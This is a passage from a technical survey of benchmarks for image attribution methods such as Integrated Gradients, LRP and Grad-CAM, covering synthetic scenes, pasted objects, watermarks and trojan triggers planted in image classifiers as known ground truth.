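| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
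| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

These figures are optimistic because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods and ten ways of merging the colour channels, and kept whatever scored best against the masks for the simple questions. Someone explaining a real network couldn't do this, and the choice greatly affects the scores. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one, which differs from the grey surface everywhere. LRP's result comes from a rule that keeps only positive terms, with a special rule for the input layer. With the ε-rule in every layer, it scored very poorly.

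Grad-CAM scores low partly because its resolution is coarse and many of the objects are small. Arras and colleagues also point out that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which dilutes information about where the network is sensitive.

The network could have used something other than the target object, such as its shadow, which the masks leave out. Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The scores of the best methods barely changed, which supports using the masks to judge attributions. But attribution on the other objects isn't always an error, because the network may need them to work out which object the question is about. Integrated Gradients put about a quarter of its attribution on these other objects.

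The complex questions make this problem worse. For a question about objects the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a broader one adds the other small objects, and the broadest adds every object the program processed to find the sphere. Arras and colleagues provide all three because the relevant objects can be defined in more than one way. LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 0.15 with the narrowest mask but by only 0.04 with the broadest. The size of the lead therefore depends mostly on which objects count as relevant.

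### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure how important each region is to the network instead of choosing the important regions in advance. They render cartoon birds with five parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Each of the 50 classes has a unique combination of these parts. To measure the beak's importance, they render the same bird without a beak and record how far the class score drops.

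Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images so that birds with missing parts would be ordinary inputs for the network. They counted every class that still matched as correct.

Hesse and colleagues ran six tests on 24 combinations of networks and methods. They combine four of the tests into a completeness score, which is high if a map marks enough parts to identify the bird and few irrelevant ones. Another test compares how the map ranks the five parts with how they rank by measured drop in score. Hesse and colleagues rescale this rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. The table gives it on the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. RISE, one of the methods, covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score.

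| Method | Completeness: VGG16 | Completeness: ResNet-50 | Completeness: vision transformer | Correlation: VGG16 | Correlation: ResNet-50 | Correlation: vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

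The maps were much better at finding relevant parts than at ranking them. No combination exceeded a correlation of 0.58, and gradient times input was close to guessing. The best method also varied with the network. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of the four methods on VGG16 but was behind both Integrated Gradients and RISE on ResNet-50. BagNet had the highest overall score. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so an attribution map describes it almost literally.

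Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion in the saturated two-input network. The 50 classes are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations, so only about one class in five has the same tail, wings and beak as another. The network can therefore often still identify the class when any one part is removed. The measured drops may then be small, and the maps have to reproduce a ranking of minor differences. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the network processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

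### Silhouettes and a three-number classifier

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the FunnyBirds approach to black-and-white images, time series and tables of numbers. For the images, they reduced the birds to silhouettes and dropped three classes that differed from others only in colour. They again defined a part's importance as how much the network's output changes when the part is removed, and compared these importance values with the maps from six methods.

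Two of the measures ranked the methods in almost opposite orders. On the first, the overlap between the map and the true distribution of importance (1 is a perfect match), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored highest with 0.380 and LIME scored lowest with 0.293. On the second, a variant of AUROC, LIME scored highest with 0.932, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.510, about the same as guessing. LIME scores whole regions of similar pixels, which in these images separates the bird from the background almost automatically. That is enough for a high AUROC, but LIME still distributed its attribution badly among the parts. The overlap scores of the gradient-based methods had standard deviations larger than their averages, so they don't support a fine ranking.

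Removing a part from a silhouette can also damage the part behind it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set the removed part's pixels to the background value, so removing an eye would cut a hole in the head. In a coloured FunnyBirds image, removing an eye reveals the head behind it.

The results for tables show how the definition of importance can determine which method scores best. The network received three numbers between 0 and 1, and "removing" a number meant lowering it by 0.01. The input gradient matched the resulting ground truth almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.980, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients. The gradient scored higher because the test defined importance as the change in output after a tiny change in input, which is sensitivity, the quantity that the gradient measures.

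### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used drawn shapes to test evaluation scores that don't need a known answer. The six classes were filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, which they placed on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The colour, size, rotation and position of the shapes varied at random. All the classes shared the same set of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds.

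Domeniconi and colleagues computed maps with ten methods, five of them relatives of Grad-CAM, and measured how closely each map resembled the mask. They then checked which evaluation scores agreed with this measure. Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It records how much the network's confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map, so a map that marks every pixel equally gets the best possible result. Their own score, ARCC, agreed most. It combines a pixel-removal test with a measure of the map's stability and a penalty for marking too much. On FunnyBirds, ARCC was no better than the removal test alone.

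They also proposed RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers of a network to get a sharper one. It usually improved the ARCC score on ordinary photographs. But multiplication tends to leave fewer bright pixels, which raises the score, so comparing the maps with the masks of the drawn shapes would have been more convincing.

A mask of the drawn pixels excludes the interior of an empty circle, where the background shows through. An empty circle differs from a filled one only in its interior, so a network has to use those pixels to tell the two classes apart.

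### Absent objects, counts and relations

The empty circle is a mild case, because the missing fill has a definite location, as did the missing T in the linear problem of XAI-TRIS. In SMERF, the boxes can be anywhere. Under the rule "1 if the large box is present", half of the combinations are labeled 0 because they have no large box, and no pixels show its absence more than any others. For these images, Kim and colleagues define no object that a map should highlight, and only check whether the map avoids the irrelevant objects.

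In their evaluation of complex questions, Arras and colleagues exclude questions about whether an object exists if the answer is "no", because nothing in the scene matches. They also exclude counting questions, on which the network was less accurate. Counting questions would still be hard to evaluate with a perfect network. If the answer is "three cubes", the obvious mask is the three cubes, but the answer also depends on there being no fourth cube anywhere else in the scene.

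Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of rule in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. Each image in one dataset contains two of three shapes, and the label is the missing shape. In another, the label says whether the number of triangles is odd or even. They trained a generative network to turn each image into a similar one of another class, instead of using masks. They then copied the highest-scoring pixels from the original into the new image and measured how quickly the classifier returned to the original class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

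For the missing shape, Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 with its usual baseline, the same as random pixels, and 0.91 with the generated image as the baseline. Simply marking the pixels that differed between the two images also scored 0.91, so most of the gain came from having a suitable image to compare with. The comparison also replaces the vague question "why are there no circles?" with "which changes would give the image a different label?", which can be answered by marking pixels.

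*What is Missing?* (2026) proposes looking for absent features in other images, by computing attribution maps for a class on images from different classes to find what the network treats as evidence against it. If the class is "no circles", a circle in another image should get a negative score. The paper warns that attribution maps are noisy and that a negative score alone doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. The method also identifies what counts against the class in general, so it doesn't determine which pixels to mark in the image without circles.

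Counts and relations are hard to capture in an attribution map even when all the relevant objects are visible. If the label depends on whether the number of triangles is odd, removing any triangle changes the label, but so does adding one in any empty spot. A map can also show which objects take part in a relation without showing what the relation is. For an image with both of SMERF's boxes, the rules "1 if both boxes are present" and "1 if at least one box is present" give each box the same Shapley value of 1/2, so the two correct maps are identical. Removing one box distinguishes the rules, because the output falls to 0 under the first and stays at 1 under the second.

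## Photographs with planted objects, marks and altered labels

Researchers can alter a photograph in a controlled way, for instance by writing a word on it or pasting in an object. These semi-natural images have the textures and clutter that drawn scenes lack, and the researchers still know where the planted part is and how it relates to the label. However, the rest of the photograph may contain other evidence for the label, so a network could ignore the planted part.

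### Captions on photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In other versions, they replaced some captions with random words, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of random captions.

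Kim and colleagues tested whether each network relied on the caption or the picture by giving it photographs without captions, on which a network that relied on captions should do badly. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of random captions in training, so the networks relied more on the picture when captions were less reliable.

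Fifty people then looked at attribution maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for the network with no random captions and the one with only random captions. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. They identified the more important clue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

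The 52% reflects both the maps and the people reading them. People might misread a map that divides attribution correctly, because sharp white letters attract the eye. Testing the networks without captions also doesn't show that they ignore captions. If the captions are always correct in training, a network that does well without them may still use them when they are present. Writing "cab" on a photograph of a cucumber would have been a stricter test. The network trained with only random captions avoids this problem, since it had nothing to learn from them. Even for that network, people who looked at the maps for cabs saw no difference in importance between picture and caption.

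The paper's own method, TCAV, finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. It then computes the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. These scores agreed well with the accuracy checks, but TCAV does not produce a map, so it cannot show where in an image the evidence is.

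### The same dog in two networks

Been Kim, the first author of the caption experiment, later worked with Mengjiao Yang on a much larger dataset, BAM. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes. BAM has 10 classes of objects, including dogs and backpacks, and 10 classes of scenes, including bamboo forests and bedrooms. It has 1,000 images for each combination of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. The object is between a third and half the size of the scene and appears at a random position.

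Every image has two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet50 network on the object labels and another on the scene labels. The same dog pixels are therefore relevant to the object network's task but irrelevant to the scene network's. The table shows the accuracy of both networks when one part of the image is missing. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
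|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, criticise such checks for using images unlike those in training. A network might fail on them because they look unfamiliar, even if it normally uses the part that remains. For these two networks, the dataset's design largely answers this criticism. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither the object nor the scene contains information about the other's label. The pasted objects also come from other photographs, so they can hardly help a network cancel noise in the scene.

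Zhou and colleagues' second objection is stronger. Cutting a dog out of an image leaves a hole in the shape of a dog. The object network could use this outline, so a map that marks scene pixels along the dog's edge might be correct.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was for identifying the class. They trained ten scene networks on images in which every bamboo forest contained a dog. In the first dataset, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was enough to identify the class. Each later dataset added the dog to one more class, until it was in all ten and no longer helped to tell them apart. Removing the dog from the test images of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when the dog had appeared in up to six classes. With seven or more classes, removing it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Yang and Kim describe a general decline in importance,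 but the results look more like two levels than a gradual slope. The objection about unfamiliar images also applies more strongly here, since the scene alone is always enough to identify the class and the networks had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog.

### Three scores for false positives

BAM measures false positive attribution. For a network f and an image x, Yang and Kim keep only the positive scores in the attribution map, rescale them to the range 0 to 1, and average them over the object's region to get g(f, x). They compute three metrics from this average.

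The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images:

average of g(f₁, x) − average of g(f₂, x)

Here f₁ is the network that relies more on the object, so a good method should give a large positive value. An edge detector always scores 0 because its output doesn't depend on the network.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images for which

g(f, scene with object) < g(f, scene without object)

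The same region is compared with and without a pasted dog. The dog covers part of the scene that could have helped the network, so the region should receive less attribution when the dog is present. A randomly chosen region gives about 50%.

The input independence rate looks for maps that stay the same when they should. Yang and Kim add a patch δ that leaves the network's output almost unchanged, and compute the share of images for which

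|g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < 0.1

They chose the threshold of 10% by eye, because larger changes were clearly visible in some of the maps.

Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score of the pixel attribution methods, slightly below TCAV's. As the dog became less informative across the ten scene networks, Grad-CAM's attribution to it fell along with the accuracy difference, while the other maps changed much less. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed, and all of them showed the dog's outline.

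Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the input dependence rate, but the gradient had a low model contrast score. This can happen because the input dependence rate counts how often attribution falls, however slightly, while the contrast score depends on the size of the difference. Yang and Kim recommend choosing a method according to which of these properties matters for the application.

### A dog that leaves the output unchanged

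The patch for the third score starts out as a picture of a dog. Yang and Kim then adjust its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − η‖δ‖ + R

The first term keeps all the class scores close to their original values. The second, weighted by η, stops the patch from fading away. R keeps the pixel values valid and the changes mostly inside the patch. The result still looks like a dog. In one example, the vector of class scores had a length of 31.9, and adding the patch moved it by only 0.2. This test works for any network with accessible gradients and needs no special training data.

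Most of the methods failed the test. In over 80% of the images, they gave the region much more attribution after the dog was added. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fail because they multiply by pixel values. If a network is roughly linear around the image, adding the patch changes the class score by Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i and δᵢ is the change in that pixel's value. The optimisation finds a patch for which the positive and negative terms cancel. The derivatives stay about the same, so the gradient map does too. But gradient times input changes by wᵢδᵢ at every pixel, so an imprint of the dog appears in the map.

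For example, suppose two pixels have derivatives of 1 and −1, and the patch adds 5 to both. The output and the gradient don't change, but gradient times input rises by 5 for the first pixel and falls by 5 for the second.

These changes add up to zero, which is the correct contribution for the patch as a whole. The patch looks important partly because Yang and Kim discard negative scores before averaging, so only the 5 remains. Many published heat maps also hide the sign, so the test is good evidence that those maps can mislead, but weaker evidence against the signed scores themselves. This explanation doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, because it doesn't multiply by the input and still draws the edges of the dog.

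### What a comparison between networks can establish

The accuracy table shows that the dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network, so a correct method should attribute more to the dog in the object network. Nobody knows exactly how much attribution the dog should get there, because the object network might rely on the whole dog or only the head.

Comparing the two maps for the same image also controls for how conspicuous the dog is and measures each method on its own scale. A method that always returned a blank map would do well on a test that only required low scores on an unimportant dog, but its model contrast score would be 0. Randomisation tests, which compare a trained network with one whose weights are random, are based on similar reasoning, as is a 2026 experiment that uses one watermark in several roles.

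The comparison misses errors common to both maps, because they cancel. For example, if one method gives the dog an average attribution of 0.3 in the object network and 0.1 in the scene network, and another gives 0.9 and 0.7, both have a contrast of 0.2, but the second would lead users to believe that the scene network relies on dogs. The comparison also doesn't show whether a method has missed important pixels or distributed attribution correctly within the dog. Judging a single map requires a network that could only have succeeded by using the planted part.

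### Labels reassigned at random

Zhou and colleagues obtain such networks by first making the original photographs useless for predicting the label. They begin with photographs of two bird species and proceed in two steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species.
2. Alter the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image of one class.

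A network that ignores the alteration can't have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r), however well it recognises birds. This limit is 80% when r = 0.8 and 50% when r = 0.5, which makes the new labels as random as coin tosses. A network that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the alteration. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the probability of guessing at least 190 labels correctly is below 10⁻⁴³, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

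This step matters because a network can often use more than one clue. In a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds, Julius Adebayo and colleagues matched each animal with particular backgrounds and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues re-examined the dataset and found that a network trained on it did well when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal, so the accuracy test had not shown which of them the network used.

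The ground-truth mask covers every place where an alteration could occur, even in unaltered images, because a missing watermark can also indicate the class.

There were five kinds of alteration:

- blurring everything outside a circle
- darkening the centre
- shifting the colours in a vertical stripe
- replacing random pixels in a stripe
- adding a watermark with "IMG" and four random digits, at a random position inside a fixed rectangle

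Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration. They evaluated the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. Since only the alteration predicts the label, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the mask.

None of the five methods Zhou and colleagues tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently achieved this. SHAP was best, but when the mask covered 40% of the image, it put an average of only 69% of its attribution inside the mask, compared with 40% for a uniform map. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default when there is none. Methods such as LIME, which cover parts of the image, can hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

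They also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks had to rely more on the alteration, so its share of the attribution should have risen too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Making the alterations more visible did not reliably increase it either, with the same exception.

For some of the alterations, pixels outside the mask can contribute to the high accuracy, although Zhou and colleagues argue that they can't. A network can compare the centre of a photograph with its surroundings to decide whether the centre has been darkened. The surrounding pixels then act as suppressors, and an attribution method that marks them as important is wrong only if importance means association with the label. Detecting a watermark requires much less comparison, because the letters are recognisable on their own, so the watermark results are the least ambiguous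 in the experiment.

### When the bird is also informative

For values of r above 0.5, the bird and the alteration both predict the label, and no single division of credit is obviously right. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to set a lower limit. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most r with the bird alone, and close to 1 with the alteration, whether or not the bird is available. Averaging over the two orders of adding them, the alteration's Shapley value is

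½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − accuracy with the bird alone)] ≥ ½(1.5 − r)

The two Shapley values always add up to 1/2, so the alteration should get at least 1.5 − r of the total, or 80% when r = 0.7.

In 120 further networks, SHAP's attribution to the watermark region fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient also stayed close to the predicted range, but only for images with a watermark. The other alterations showed no such pattern, even for SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

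These results are harder to interpret than those for r = 0.5. With r = 1, a network could classify perfectly by the bird and ignore the watermark, and a map of that network should leave the watermark blank. The formula still gives a minimum of 50% for the watermark, because the network's full accuracy is counted toward the watermark whenever the watermark reveals the label, even if the network never uses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive. A map outside the predicted range may therefore still describe the network correctly when r is close to 1.

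### Trojan triggers

Reassigning half the labels produces a network that has learned little about birds. A trojan, or backdoor, studied in security research, is a known cause that can be planted in a network that otherwise works normally. It is a hidden rule that makes the network output a chosen class whenever a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the image. An attacker can plant one by adding the trigger to a few training images and changing their labels. Adding the trigger to a new image then changes the prediction, which is direct evidence that the network uses it.

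Lin, Lee and Celik (*What Do You See?*, 2020) tested seven methods this way on 36 networks with trojans, using ImageNet photographs. They drew a rectangle around the bright areas of each map and computed the rectangle's IoU with the trigger. The table shows their results when the trigger was a grey square of 60 × 60 pixels, either always in the bottom right corner or in a random place. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and feature ablation is a form of occlusion that covers fixed groups of pixels.

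| Method | VGG16, corner | VGG16, random | ResNet50, corner | ResNet50, random | AlexNet, corner | AlexNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
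| Feature ablation | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Four different methods come first in at least one column. Occlusion did well when the trigger was in the corner and very badly when it was elsewhere. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its fixed grid of windows, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because on ResNet50 occlusion found the smallest trigger (20 × 20 pixels) better in a random place (0.68) than in the corner (0.50).

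Lin and colleagues also replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original photograph and checked whether the network returned to the correct class. LIME did best on this measure, but it gives an advantage to rectangles that are too large, since one around the whole image would succeed every time. For the smallest trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on ResNet50 restored the correct class every time with an IoU of only 0.16.

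Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested 16 methods with more varied triggers. They added a patch of 64 × 64 pixels to one in every 3,000 training images. A smiley made the network predict "bullfrog", and a clownfish made it predict "albatross". They varied the colours and positions of the patches and blurred their edges so that the network would not just learn to react to a sharp border. The smiley worked on 95.8% of new images and the clownfish on 93.3%. Together, all 12 of the paper's trojans lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

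They measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's mask over 100 images, on a ResNet50 and a VGG19, and compared it with that of a simple edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME, feature ablation and two other methods that alter the input were modestly better than it on average. The remaining methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, were not better on average.

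An earlier test scored 16 such methods by the average absolute difference between map and mask. All of them except occlusion scored worse than a blank map on almost every image. This measure makes the methods look worse than they are, because the patch covers only 8% of the image. A blank map therefore has an error of just 0.08, while a map with a uniform background of 0.1 has an error of about 0.17. Correlation is a better choice because a uniform background doesn't affect it.

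A map that marked only the trigger could still get a correlation near zero, because the maps contained values from −1 to 1 and strong positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels could cancel out. The mask is also incomplete for some triggers. A green star made the network predict "orangutan" only when it was on a photograph of a wallet. The network had to recognise both the wallet and the star, so a map that marked both would be right. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

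For a later benchmark, BackX, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted semi-transparent and invisible triggers in networks for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs (*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*). Gradient-based methods found clearly more of the semi-transparent triggers on all three datasets when the researchers took the absolute values of the attribution scores. These methods and Integrated Gradients located triggers better when they explained the raw class scores instead of the probabilities, while Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities.

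Yang and colleagues then compared nine methods, using the settings that suited each family best. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean image, then measured how often the trigger still worked and how much of it each method had found. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients and its relatives did best on the traffic signs. Both groups generally outperformed Grad-CAM and FullGrad. More visible triggers were no easier to find, much as Zhou and colleagues had observed for most of their alterations.

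Grad-CAM did best among the pixel methods in BAM's comparison between networks, but poorly in BackX. In BAM, a map only has to change over a large object when the object stops mattering, which a coarse map can do, while a method does well in BackX by picking out the individual pixels of the trigger. BackX can't confirm occlusion's success in the test by Casper and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which they considered unreliable and slow.

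## The same watermark as a clue, as noise and as a novelty

In the experiments described so far, researchers had added the watermark themselves. Attribution maps have also revealed a watermark that nobody had noticed, and the case became a prominent example of what such maps can do. A later experiment gave the same watermark three roles in training to test whether maps highlight a watermark because the network relies on it or because it is easy to see.

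### The horse watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 classes of objects. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, but the neural network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About 20% of the dataset's horse photographs had a similar watermark.

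Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. The map was useful for suggesting what to edit, but even if it were unreliable, the edits would show that the classifier relied on the watermark.

Removing the watermark barely changed the neural network's prediction or its LRP map, so a visible watermark does not always show up in such a map. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, so the difference between the classifiers' maps may partly reflect the rules.

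*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) treats the high relevance of a horse watermark in an attribution map as confirmation that a VGG16 network relied on the watermark. That inference works only if the map would not have highlighted the watermark for a network that did not rely on it.

### Three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. Their watermark was a pale, translucent logo with some text, at the top of the image. They trained small convolutional networks in three settings:

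- Clue: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- Noise: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- Novelty: no training image has it, so it appears only in test images.

For each setting, they split the photographs into training and test images in five ways, and trained five networks per split from different random starting weights. The table shows how well the networks told dogs from cats, measured as AUROC times 100 for ranking dog photographs above cat photographs.

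| Training setting | Test images: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Test images: half of each marked | Test images: none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Noise | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Novelty | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The clue networks' score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had relied on it. The noise networks scored about the same on all three test sets. The novelty networks did worse when watermarks appeared.

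### Four explanations and their predictions

Clark and colleagues considered four reasons why a map might mark the watermark:

- Informativeness: the map marks what helps the network tell the classes apart. The watermark should get high attribution in the clue setting and low attribution in the other two. Its absence is equally informative when its position is fixed, so in the clue setting the same area should also get high attribution in images without a watermark.
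- Suppression: the network uses the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the picture underneath. Attribution should be much higher in the noise setting than in the novelty setting.
- Novelty: the map marks whatever was missing from the training data. Attribution should be high only in the novelty setting.
- Salience: the map marks whatever stands out in the image, such as bright areas and sharp edges. Attribution should be high in all three settings whenever the watermark is present.

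They made two versions of every test image, with and without the watermark, and computed five attribution maps for each: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), Deconvnet and two versions of LRP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-αβ weights positive and negative terms differently. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A uniform map has a ratio of 1. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that the watermark gets about 24% of the attribution.

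The table shows the average ratios for cat photographs. The ratios for dogs were mostly slightly lower. The last two rows are not attribution methods. The Laplace filter detects edges, and the raw image uses each pixel's brightness as its score.

| Method | Clue, marked | Noise, marked | Novelty, marked | Unmarked, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
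| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

The watermark raised the ratio in every setting. For Integrated Gradients, it added 0.78 in the clue networks and 0.69 in the noise networks, so most of the increase did not depend on whether the watermark was informative. In the clue networks, the absence of a watermark was also informative, but it barely affected the ratio. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

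The edge filter produced similar ratios without using a network, and Clark and colleagues had already found in XAI-TRIS that such filters often rival attribution methods. They conclude that salience is the main reason for the high scores, but that informativeness and novelty cannot be completely dismissed, since the ratios were consistently a little higher in the clue setting than in the noise setting, and highest in the novelty setting.

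### How small the effect of training was

Clark and colleagues summarise these differences with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. Across all settings, the presence of a watermark accounted for 45% (Deconvnet) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation. Whether the network came from the clue or the noise setting accounted for only 2 to 3%. The setting accounted for more in comparisons with the novelty setting, up to 33% for Deconvnet.

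The figure of 2 to 3% understates the effect of training. Half of the images in this calculation have no watermark, and on those the clue and noise networks could hardly differ. The large gap between marked and unmarked images also adds to the total variation, which lowers the share due to training. The published averages and standard errors imply that among watermarked images alone, the difference between clue and noise accounts for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation, with the highest value for LRP-αβ.

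It is also unclear how large the difference should have been. The watermark alone would give an AUROC of only 0.80, while the noise networks reached 0.89 from the rest of the photograph, so an accurate map of a clue network should still attribute plenty to the animal. But the overlap between the settings is a serious problem for anyone with a single map. A ratio of 1.8 for Integrated Gradients could easily come from either a clue network or a noise network, and a user who saw the watermark highlighted could not tell which.

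### Reversing the colour scale

The watermark is both bright and full of sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. This changed the numbers that encode the pixels but not how the pictures looked. The networks were about as accurate as before, and the edge filter gave identical results.

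For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three settings. For Integrated Gradients, it lowered the ratio in the clue and noise settings and made no visible difference in the novelty setting. The clue networks still relied on the watermark, but these maps assigned less attribution to it than to the same area without the watermark.

The formulas explain most of this. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, with the baseline of zero that Clark and colleagues used, also multiply by the pixel's value. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9. Its derivative is multiplied by 0.9 on the normal scale and by 0.1 on the reversed scale, so its score shrinks to a ninth if the derivative has the same size. Reversing the scale is equivalent to switching from a black baseline to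 a white one.

Other experiments have shown the same effect with dark features. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020), a classifier had to detect black squares in a random half of 4,000 images. Rectified Gradients, which multiplies by the input, gave the squares a score of exactly zero, although only the squares distinguished the two classes. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) found that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat, and attributed this bias to the baseline rather than the network.

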